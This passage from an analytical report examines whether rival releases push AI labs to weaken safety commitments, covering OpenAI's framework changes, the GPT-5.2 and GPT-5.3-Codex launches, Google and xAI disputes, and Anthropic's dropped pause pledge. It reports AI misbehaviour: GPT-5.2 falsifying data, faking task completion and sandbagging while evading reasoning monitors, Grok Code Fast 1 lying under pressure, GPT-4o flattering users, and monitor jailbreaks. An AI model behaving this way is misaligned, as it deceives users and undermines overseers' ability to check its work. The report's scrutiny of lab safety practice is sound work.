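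The dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion rating had shown that this difficulty was real. But it also suggests that the rule on persuasion might soon have delayed a launch, giving OpenAI a commercial reason to remove it. Competition isn't the only possible explanation. Goldman and Kahn note that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers had also made testing for such risks voluntary, which concerned some members of the European Parliament, so companies rushing to release models were not alone in doubting these tests.

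In May 2026 OpenAI again included manipulation in its published risks, listing it beside hacking, weapons and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document on its legal obligations. OpenAI still preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand, and described its approach as exploratory.

#### Low, Medium and the limit on release

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium ratings because they played no part in its decisions. This is mostly true, since it could release a model with either rating. But when a model moved from Low to Medium in biology, outsiders could expect trouble from the next one. The lowest official level is now High, so they no longer get that warning from the ratings.

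Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to the score with safeguards in place, so a model with dangerous abilities could already pass. The 2023 rules required OpenAI to rerun its evaluations on the model with safeguards in place, and the score had to fall. Under the new rules, OpenAI instead judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called the old method flawed, and it may well have been, but outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement.

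#### Safety drills

OpenAI also "deprioritized" the yearly drills that were partly meant to prepare it for commercial pressure, in favour of continually attacking and assessing its own safeguards. Constant testing may well find more technical faults than an annual exercise, but it does nothing to prepare managers for when a rival launches something better and the safety team asks for more time. This is one of the document's most relevant changes for judging whether surprise releases weaken commitments, and critics hardly mentioned it.

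### The competitor clause, condition by condition

The 2023 framework had no clause about competitors. Under the 2025 clause, if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for the same kind of risk. The clause covers only safeguards, so it does not permit OpenAI to shorten its tests or raise a threshold.

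As with Google DeepMind's similar provision, the reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. Suppose a rival gives everyone a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would then prevent fewer attacks, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's customers would still face burdens such as refused requests and identity checks, for less benefit.

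Four conditions limit the clause.

**OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen.** OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its summary of the changes, that it would confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would need evidence that the rival's model has reached High or Critical and that its safeguards are worse, so a rumour or an impressive benchmark score should not be enough. Getting this evidence is feasible when a company publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, because anyone can then test the model. It is much harder when customers can reach the model only through the rival's servers. OpenAI does not say what counts as rigorous, and no outside body has to agree with its conclusion.

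**OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.** This is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, and it makes an adjustment less attractive, since OpenAI would have to admit lowering its requirements because of a rival. But OpenAI doesn't promise to name the rival, publish its evidence or give notice before the release.

**The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.** OpenAI only has to "assess" that this is so, and it doesn't promise to show its assessment to anyone. The word "meaningfully" also leaves room for some increase. Whether a change meets this condition may be less obvious than the marginal-risk argument suggests, because an ability that already exists in a model with few users, or in one that is difficult to run, can still be harmful in a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

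**OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's**, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information that supports its claim to be more protective. If every lab had this condition and measured safeguards in the same way, no lab could use the clause to go below the least careful one. The others could still move down almost to that lab's level, and if the rival had no safeguards, being more protective would require very little. Labs also have no common measure of safeguards. One might have better filters and the other stricter identity checks, and each could sincerely believe it was more careful.

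Most of the public criticism ignored these conditions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, said that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". The critics were right that OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what its rivals did, but a company that wanted complete freedom to copy them would not have promised to announce each adjustment and remain more careful than they were.

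A less prominent passage in the same framework may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other evidence, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a similar model is already available elsewhere, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

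OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause, since doing so would require a public acknowledgement and none has come to light. When Astra reached the Critical level in 2026, OpenAI demanded stronger safeguards. By then, the company was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The lack of an announcement does not show whether rivals' models have influenced the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary judgements.

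### Whether R1 caused the revision

The summit paper of 7 February is the main evidence that R1 did not set off the revision. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was "actively working on a revised version" of the framework and planned to publish it later that year. OpenAI planned to refine the framework's risk thresholds and methods for reducing risk, using what it had learned from a year of testing, expert feedback and research.

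Work on the revision very likely started before R1, though the paper can't prove it because it came out 18 days after R1. A company would have trouble gathering a year's lessons, beginning a rewrite and clearing a public statement about it in that time, and only eleven days separated the paper from Altman's post. The revision was also due regardless of R1, as OpenAI had called the first version a living document and more than a year had passed.

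An early start on the revision does not show when OpenAI decided on each part of it. The February paper does not mention a competitor clause, and it still lists persuasion among the risks the framework covered. OpenAI could have already planned to add the clause and drop persuasion without announcing it, or it could have decided on both changes during the following 67 days.

R1 could hardly have triggered the clause. In April OpenAI stated that even its own most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, and R1 was roughly level with one of OpenAI's older models. But R1 did show that a company outside the small group of leading American labs could catch up quickly and give its model away. OpenAI may have had such companies in mind when it cited the "growing number of labs" and "continual frontier AI proliferation"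 among its reasons for updating the framework. DeepSeek is one of several companies that fit that description, and OpenAI names none of them when giving those reasons. OpenAI may also have borrowed the idea for the clause, since it is not the only lab with one.

The timing of the new framework may have had more to do with OpenAI's o3 than with DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI published the framework one day before it released o3, so it no longer had to rate o3 for persuasion, which would have been convenient whether or not R1 existed. A draft from before R1's release on 20 January 2025 could show whether OpenAI had already planned the competitor clause, but OpenAI has not published one.

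## Gemini 3 and the release of GPT-5.2, late 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, and on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The launch probably came earlier than OpenAI had planned, though the company denies that it was a response to Google. It is harder to tell whether safety testing suffered, because OpenAI's detailed system card omits how much time the testers had.

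### How much Gemini 3 surprised OpenAI

Google put Gemini 3 into products with billions of users on the first day and told reporters that no earlier model had reached its search engine so fast, according to Goldman. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model also overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers to the same question (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*).

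Google's researchers credited part of Gemini 3's progress to better pretraining, the first stage of building a model. This was a surprise because many people in the field thought that labs had already got nearly all they could out of pretraining. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, mentioned speculation that it had caught OpenAI off guard. Altman later came close to confirming this when he told TIME, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be". However, he was looking back on a year in which Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI.

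Gemini 3 was a release shock because of how good it was, but OpenAI was already worried that Google was catching up. Google's image generator Nano Banana had been a hit in August, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. In October, weeks before Gemini 3, OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, the Journal reported. The code red came 13 days after Gemini 3 launched, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* linked it to both falling ChatGPT traffic and Google's model.

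### What the code red changed

Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). To free staff for this work, he delayed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, Hart (2025) reported in *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ as Google catches up in AI race*. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

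OpenAI's "code red" was less exceptional than the name suggests. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had declared code reds before when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Google had also declared one after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The delays show that a lab under pressure can delay work other than safety testing. Postponing advertisements was a real sacrifice for a company that had agreed to $1.4 trillion of deals for chips and data centres, but it broke no safety commitment. None of the reports lists safety testing among the work that Altman delayed.

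Altman's first priority, "better use of user signals", did carry a risk to users. These signals include data such as which of two answers people prefer. He also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. OpenAI had relied heavily on user signals in training GPT-4o, and people who worked on that model told the Journal that some staff had warned that overusing them could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o flattered its users, and families of people who became delusional or killed themselves have sued OpenAI. Experts disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence.

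This kind of harm falls outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only catastrophes. Altman could therefore ask for more use of a risky training method without weakening any of the framework's commitments. His instruction probably had little effect on GPT-5.2, which was already nearly ready. It would have mattered more for the next model, which OpenAI planned for January and which was supposed to have a better personality.

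### Whether OpenAI brought the launch forward

In the first week of December, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.2 as its first response to Gemini 3. Warren's sources expected it on 9 December, according to 9to5Mac, and said OpenAI had originally planned to release it later that month. It came out on 11 December. If the sources were right, OpenAI brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

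The Journal added that executives had overruled some employees who had asked to delay the release "to make it better". TechCrunch also wrote that they wanted time to improve the model. The phrase ordinarily means improving the product, and the Journal's reporters explicitly mentioned safety warnings elsewhere in the same story, but it could include safety work. Before GPT-4o's release, by contrast, safety teams had reportedly pleaded for more time to test.

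OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. They said the company develops several models at once and had worked on this one for "many months". Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had rushed. Kahn quotes her as telling reporters, "We don't turn around these models in just a week."

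She was almost certainly right. Companies such as Notion, Box and Zoom had been trying out GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so Kahn concluded that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, also noted that the model's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, compared with September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Eleven months of added knowledge suggests substantial new training, which OpenAI is unlikely to have started and finished in the 23 days between the releases of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

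However, a lab can spend months building a model and still choose the launch date because of a rival. Simo denied this too, saying that the code red was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", though she acknowledged that it "helps with the release". Her denial conflicts with Warren's anonymous sources. On balance their account is more convincing, since a lab's denial of this kind is weak evidence. Their account also fits Altman's memo, in which he promised staff a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. But the memo doesn't prove the date had moved, since he could have been announcing an existing plan.

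On the day it launched GPT-5.2, however, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode", which it had promised for December, to the first quarter of 2026. Simo said the company was still working on identifying teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

### What OpenAI tested

Unlike GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on the day GPT-5.2 launched. It contains results for everyday problems, such as forbidden content, jailbreaks, invented facts and deception. For the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ran four tests of the model's abilities in biology, three in hacking and four in AI research.

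Two external evaluators tested GPT-5.2. Irregular, a security company, gave the model hacking challenges with up to 1,000 turns each. The model succeeded in 83% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, all of the simulated network attacks and 73% of the challenges on avoiding detection. Apollo Research tested it for scheming and sabotage. Apollo found that the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but judged it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. OpenAI does not say how long either evaluation, or its own, lasted.

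GPT-5.1 is the most useful comparison. OpenAI released it six days before Gemini 3 and described it in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Length of the card | 4 pages | 26 pages |
| Severe-risk tests | Conclusions only | Results of 11 tests |
| External evaluators named | None | Irregular, Apollo Research |
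| Versions tested for hacking and AI research | "Near-final" | "Final" |
| Biology rating | High | High |
| Safeguards | Largely those of GPT-5 | Largely those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Time for testing | Not given | Not given |

On every line where the two releases differ, OpenAI disclosed more or tested a later version after Gemini 3 than before it. The change from testing near-final versions to testing final ones is especially welcome, since a former employee had criticised OpenAI that spring for testing one version and releasing another. But the comparison makes GPT-5.2 look better than it should, because OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 mainly as a more conversational update, while GPT-5.2 was a bigger step that called for a fuller account.

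OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from August, sets a higher standard than the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It is far longer and has sections on flattery and on whether the model obeys a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Both later cards omit these sections, so the loss of detail began before Gemini 3. A smaller gap is that OpenAI published no separate results for GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the three launch versions listed in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* (Edwards, 2025). In August, OpenAI had explained that it considered the results for GPT-5's main reasoning model a good guide to the Pro version, but it did not repeat that explanation in December.

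### The evaluation window and the thresholds

The time between OpenAI's releases fell from 97 days, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, to 29 days, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But a lab that develops several models at once can test them at the same time, so shorter gaps don't necessarily mean shorter tests. If OpenAI did bring the launch forward by up to 20 days, it must have shortened or dropped some work, and the only candidate anyone has reported is further improvement of the model.

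According to Altman's memo, OpenAI had already compared a version of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 by 1 December, so it had at least ten days to test that version before the launch. But it may have produced the final version later, and the card doesn't give the dates on which Irregular and Apollo received theirs. An insider confirmed that GPT-4o's testing was short, but none has done so for GPT-5.2, so a shorter evaluation window remains possible but unproven.

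There is also no sign that OpenAI raised a threshold. It applied its April 2025 framework and treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology, as it had GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did not invoke its competitor clause, and it did not mention Gemini 3 in the system card.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model rates High for hacking if it can either automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or automate finding and exploiting important flaws. Yet OpenAI also wrote in the card that a model must excel on all three of its hacking tests to count as High, and that even this would not be enough. It argues that past attacks causing severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. This reading is stricter than the "or" in the definition suggests,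 and it could let a model that was superb at finding flaws but poor at complete attacks stay below the threshold.

There is no reason to think OpenAI adopted this reading to get GPT-5.2 out in time. The GPT-5.1 card doesn't describe the tests, so comparing it with the GPT-5.2 card can't show when OpenAI adopted the reading. And GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI had already released, was better at hacking than GPT-5.2. It completed seven of nine simulated attacks on a network, while GPT-5.2 completed six, and it scored 11 percentage points higher on a test of flaws in web applications.

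### Known faults at launch

Simo said that OpenAI was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety", naming self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. According to the system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, improved on all three. Its rate of deception in ordinary use also fell to 1.6%, from 7.7% with GPT-5.1.

Other results were worse. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, gave safe answers to 87.8% of a set of jailbreak attempts, down from 97.6%. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on its automated grader and promised to investigate the rest "for future updates". In another test, OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking about an image it hadn't provided. When OpenAI also required a strict format, such as a single number, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1.

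OpenAI had already released a model with known faults before GPT-5.2, so doing so again is not necessarily a sign of haste. GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 at handling harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and OpenAI released it while working on improvements. Gemini 3 had not been released yet, so it can't explain that decision. Steady competitive pressure could explain it, as could a judgement that the faults were minor. The reviewer Zvi Mowshowitz saw no major safety concerns with GPT-5.2, although he gave one section of *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* the heading "Rush Job".

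In April 2026, more than four months after releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI added results to the online card on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, particularly when it was sandbagging. In some cases the model wrote that it should not use a hint telling it to do badly, but was still more likely to choose a wrong answer. OpenAI's researchers first described these tests in a paper in December 2025, so the company had not skipped an established check in its hurry to release the model.

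## Disputed launches by Google, xAI and OpenAI

Critics accused labs of breaking published commitments in four launches between March 2025 and February 2026. There are no reports that a rival's release had caught the lab off guard in any of these cases, so they help test whether surprise releases are the main reason labs loosen their commitments. If they were, labs that had not been surprised should mostly have kept their word.

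Three of the charges come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose Watchtower dashboard records changes to labs' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sums up the group's findings by saying that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. A group that looks for broken promises will tend to find some, but the labs' own documents confirm most of the basic facts, and the disagreement is mainly about what the rules required.

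### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, available to anyone for free without publishing anything about safety testing. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". Google had used the same label for Bard two years earlier. The label does little to explain the missing model card, since the public could already use the model.

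The card was still missing two weeks after the launch, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a short card later in April, roughly three weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a card.

On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians complained in an open letter to Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The letter, which PauseAI (2025) published, quoted Google's promises in Seoul to run safety tests "before deploying" a model, to provide "public transparency" about them, and to disclose how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved. The signatories said the card had no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google had also refused to tell journalists whether the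 UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The spokesperson did not mention that the institute had no access to the model before the launch.

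Google was clearly late, but it is less clear that it broke its commitments. The letter does not show that Google failed to test the model before release, and none of the phrases it quotes sets a deadline for publication. The British government was milder than the parliamentarians. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that in July the minister Feryal Clark answered a question about Google's compliance by saying that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Still, a safety report is most useful when a model is new and outsiders know least about it, and for those weeks they had no report. Google later became more open about its testers. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that test its models, including Gemini 3.

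### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI broke a much clearer rule. It had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. As *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* recounts, the Midas Project pointed out that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". The finished version took six months.

In that version, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) made deploying a system conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but no when asked plainly.

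Eight days later, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model for programming. In xAI's own tests, the model's answers were dishonest 71.9% of the time.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) never mentions the limit, although Gallagher describes xAI as claiming that it did not apply to a coding model. xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the result arose because its safety training had taught the model to answer any request that did not clearly express a forbidden purpose. Yet xAI also acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as the reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4, its main model.

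At the end of the framework, xAI allowed for a possible exception, calling it "conceivable" that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. Its example, a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders, was quite different from this release. xAI could still have cited the exception and explained its reasoning for readers to judge, but it did not.

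*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary from the blog AI Lab Watch, calls MASK nearly irrelevant to whether humans could lose control of a model. A model with secret aims might behave honestly in a test, and one that lies about mammoths is mostly following its instructions too readily. The commentary also considers the 50% threshold far too lax. These are good arguments against the rule, and they make the breach less alarming, but they don't excuse it. They also don't support xAI's excuse. As Gallagher notes, a coding model that acts on its own arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than one that only chats.

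The next models scored close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. These scores could mean that xAI had started to take the limit seriously, or that it was training its models to pass this one test.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, and the first to pass all three hacking tests that OpenAI required for that rating. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. Although OpenAI had read the threshold for High as a demanding one, it applied the rating as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that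 the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

The dispute is over what the rating required. For a model rated High in hacking, OpenAI listed safeguards against misuse by customers and, separately, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If such a model were also good at hacking, and OpenAI's staff used it throughout the company, it might disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control it.

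OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required frequent users of the model's riskier hacking abilities to prove their identity. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the monitors and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. UK AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that these jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because an attacker would still face other defences.

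OpenAI had fewer safeguards against misalignment. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". But it argued that it didn't need such a report. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined a High rating in hacking with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

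The framework's text gives this reading some support. Its table includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, though in the column that describes the risk, not the one that lists the safeguards. In 2025, long before this launch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that a High rating in hacking "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment, which suggests that the wording was not perfectly clear even to a careful and critical reader.

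But two other passages favour the critics. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI said it would require a misalignment safeguards report if a model was High or Critical in any tracked category. (Taken literally, this would also cover the models it had been rating High in biology since mid-2025, so either OpenAI had ignored the passage for months or it never meant it literally.) The second passage is stronger evidence, because it lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show a model to be safe from misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued in the report that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, instead of using that argument to skip the report. The difference is partly procedural, since a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the company's Safety Advisory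 Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption was hard to justify with confidence. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but in the same card it credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. Its mean score on Apollo Research's sabotage tests was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and Apollo found that it outperformed human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI was making that kind of argument. More reassuringly, the model solved none of Irregular's harder multi-stage scenarios, and Apollo rarely caught it deceiving anyone.

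Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that OpenAI had called its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". His point about updating the plan is hard to answer, because OpenAI had months to notice the ambiguity and announced it on the day the stricter reading would have required more work. California law had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January, so the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

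### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses much more computing power on each question. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles. The Midas Project compared this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the previous Deep Think is a fairer comparison. It had scored 45.1% in December, according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025), so the increase over ten weeks was still very large.

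Google DeepMind promised, under the framework then in force, to do a further risk assessment whenever a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google published no safety results with the upgrade. When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

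When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, it became clear that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google now lists the February version as *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. For a week, paying subscribers and selected customers had been using an unannounced model, while Google pointed to an evaluation of the model's predecessor.

Before this came out, Noam Brown of OpenAI had partly defended Google. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power people use on each question, so a determined user could already have got similar results from Gemini 3 Pro by building an elaborate system around it. He concluded that labs should work out in advance what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of computing power per task, rather than retest it whenever somebody releases a more convenient way to use that power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces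 Benchmarks, I Suppose*, answered that such systems are hard to build, and that giving everyone access to one helps attackers who couldn't have built it themselves. Brown's argument deserves serious consideration in deciding how labs should test, but it does little to defend Google here because the underlying model had changed as well.

Google's results were reassuring when they arrived. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model reached none of the Critical Capability Levels in a full evaluation, conducted mostly in Deep Think mode. The model had crossed the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think made it no better at hacking. It scored 1.27 times the human baseline on machine learning research tasks, up from 1.04, and remained below the alert threshold. It succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model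 had solved consistently.

Google dated the card only "February 2026" and did not say when it had run the tests. If it finished them before 12 February, it met its duty to assess the model, and its only failings were a week of poor disclosure and a misleading first answer. But according to Mowshowitz, Google also maintained that the upgrade had not required new tests under its framework. Nearly doubling a score on a hard reasoning test looks like a clear "material increase in performance". Google DeepMind revised the framework in April, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a largely favourable commentary, says the new version makes it easier to see when and how the company reassesses an updated model.

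### What rivals had released beforehand

None of the four launches came in a quiet month.

| Launch | Date | Some rival releases in the previous 30 days | Main form of weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 | Less disclosure |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | A limit ignored |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K2.5; Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day | Narrower reading |
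| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrower reading, less disclosure |

A comparison group with no rival release is therefore impossible. In the early 2026 discussion thread *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, one commenter listed six other recent models, most of them from the previous week, and asked whether the rate of release was "accelerating to an absurd degree".

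A release in the previous month counts as a shock, however, only if it surprised the lab, which seems unlikely in at least two of the cases. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, 13 days before xAI published its limit on lying, so xAI already knew about any pressure from GPT-5 when it wrote the rule. It must also have had Grok Code Fast 1 nearly ready. xAI could have chosen a higher limit or exempted coding models, so carelessness is a better explanation than panic.

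The release of Claude Opus 4.6 can't have caused OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex either. The two models came out on the same day, and OpenAI says it spent months working on its safeguards against hacking and that outside testers began attacking them in December. A rival's launch might have moved the announcement by a few hours, but it wouldn't explain missing safeguards that take months to build.

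The Deep Think upgrade is the best candidate for a shock. A week earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, well above anything Google had released, and Google might have rushed out its new model under the old name to retake the lead. Nobody has reported that it did, and Google could hardly have developed the model in seven days.

These cases look more like the result of steady competitive pressure than reactions to rivals' surprise releases, though the evidence for pressure is mostly circumstantial. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to reclaim its lead in AI coding, but in none of the four disputes has evidence emerged as direct as the memos about Bard or the complaints from GPT-4o's testers. Vaguely worded commitments and disorganisation could explain much of what happened.

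Four disputed launches also cannot show how often labs strain their commitments, because watchdogs rarely pay attention to launches that follow the rules. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, for example, it held back the first version of Gemini 3 Deep Think for more safety testing, and subscribers got it 16 days later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* mentioned the extra testing in passing.

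## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after Google's disputed Deep Think upgrade, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or withhold models that it could not make safe enough. It made the change openly, in a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, and named competition as one of its reasons, which labs seldom do. But the push for the rewrite had begun a year earlier, so no rival's launch that winter can have prompted it.

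### The promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Anthropic defined the ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely open, because models that would need them were still several generations away. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pause commitment: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

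*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exceptions to the pause commitment. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and said it would make the case to the US government for regulation. So for the last sixteen months of the pause commitment, a rival without equivalent safeguards could already have released Anthropic from it.

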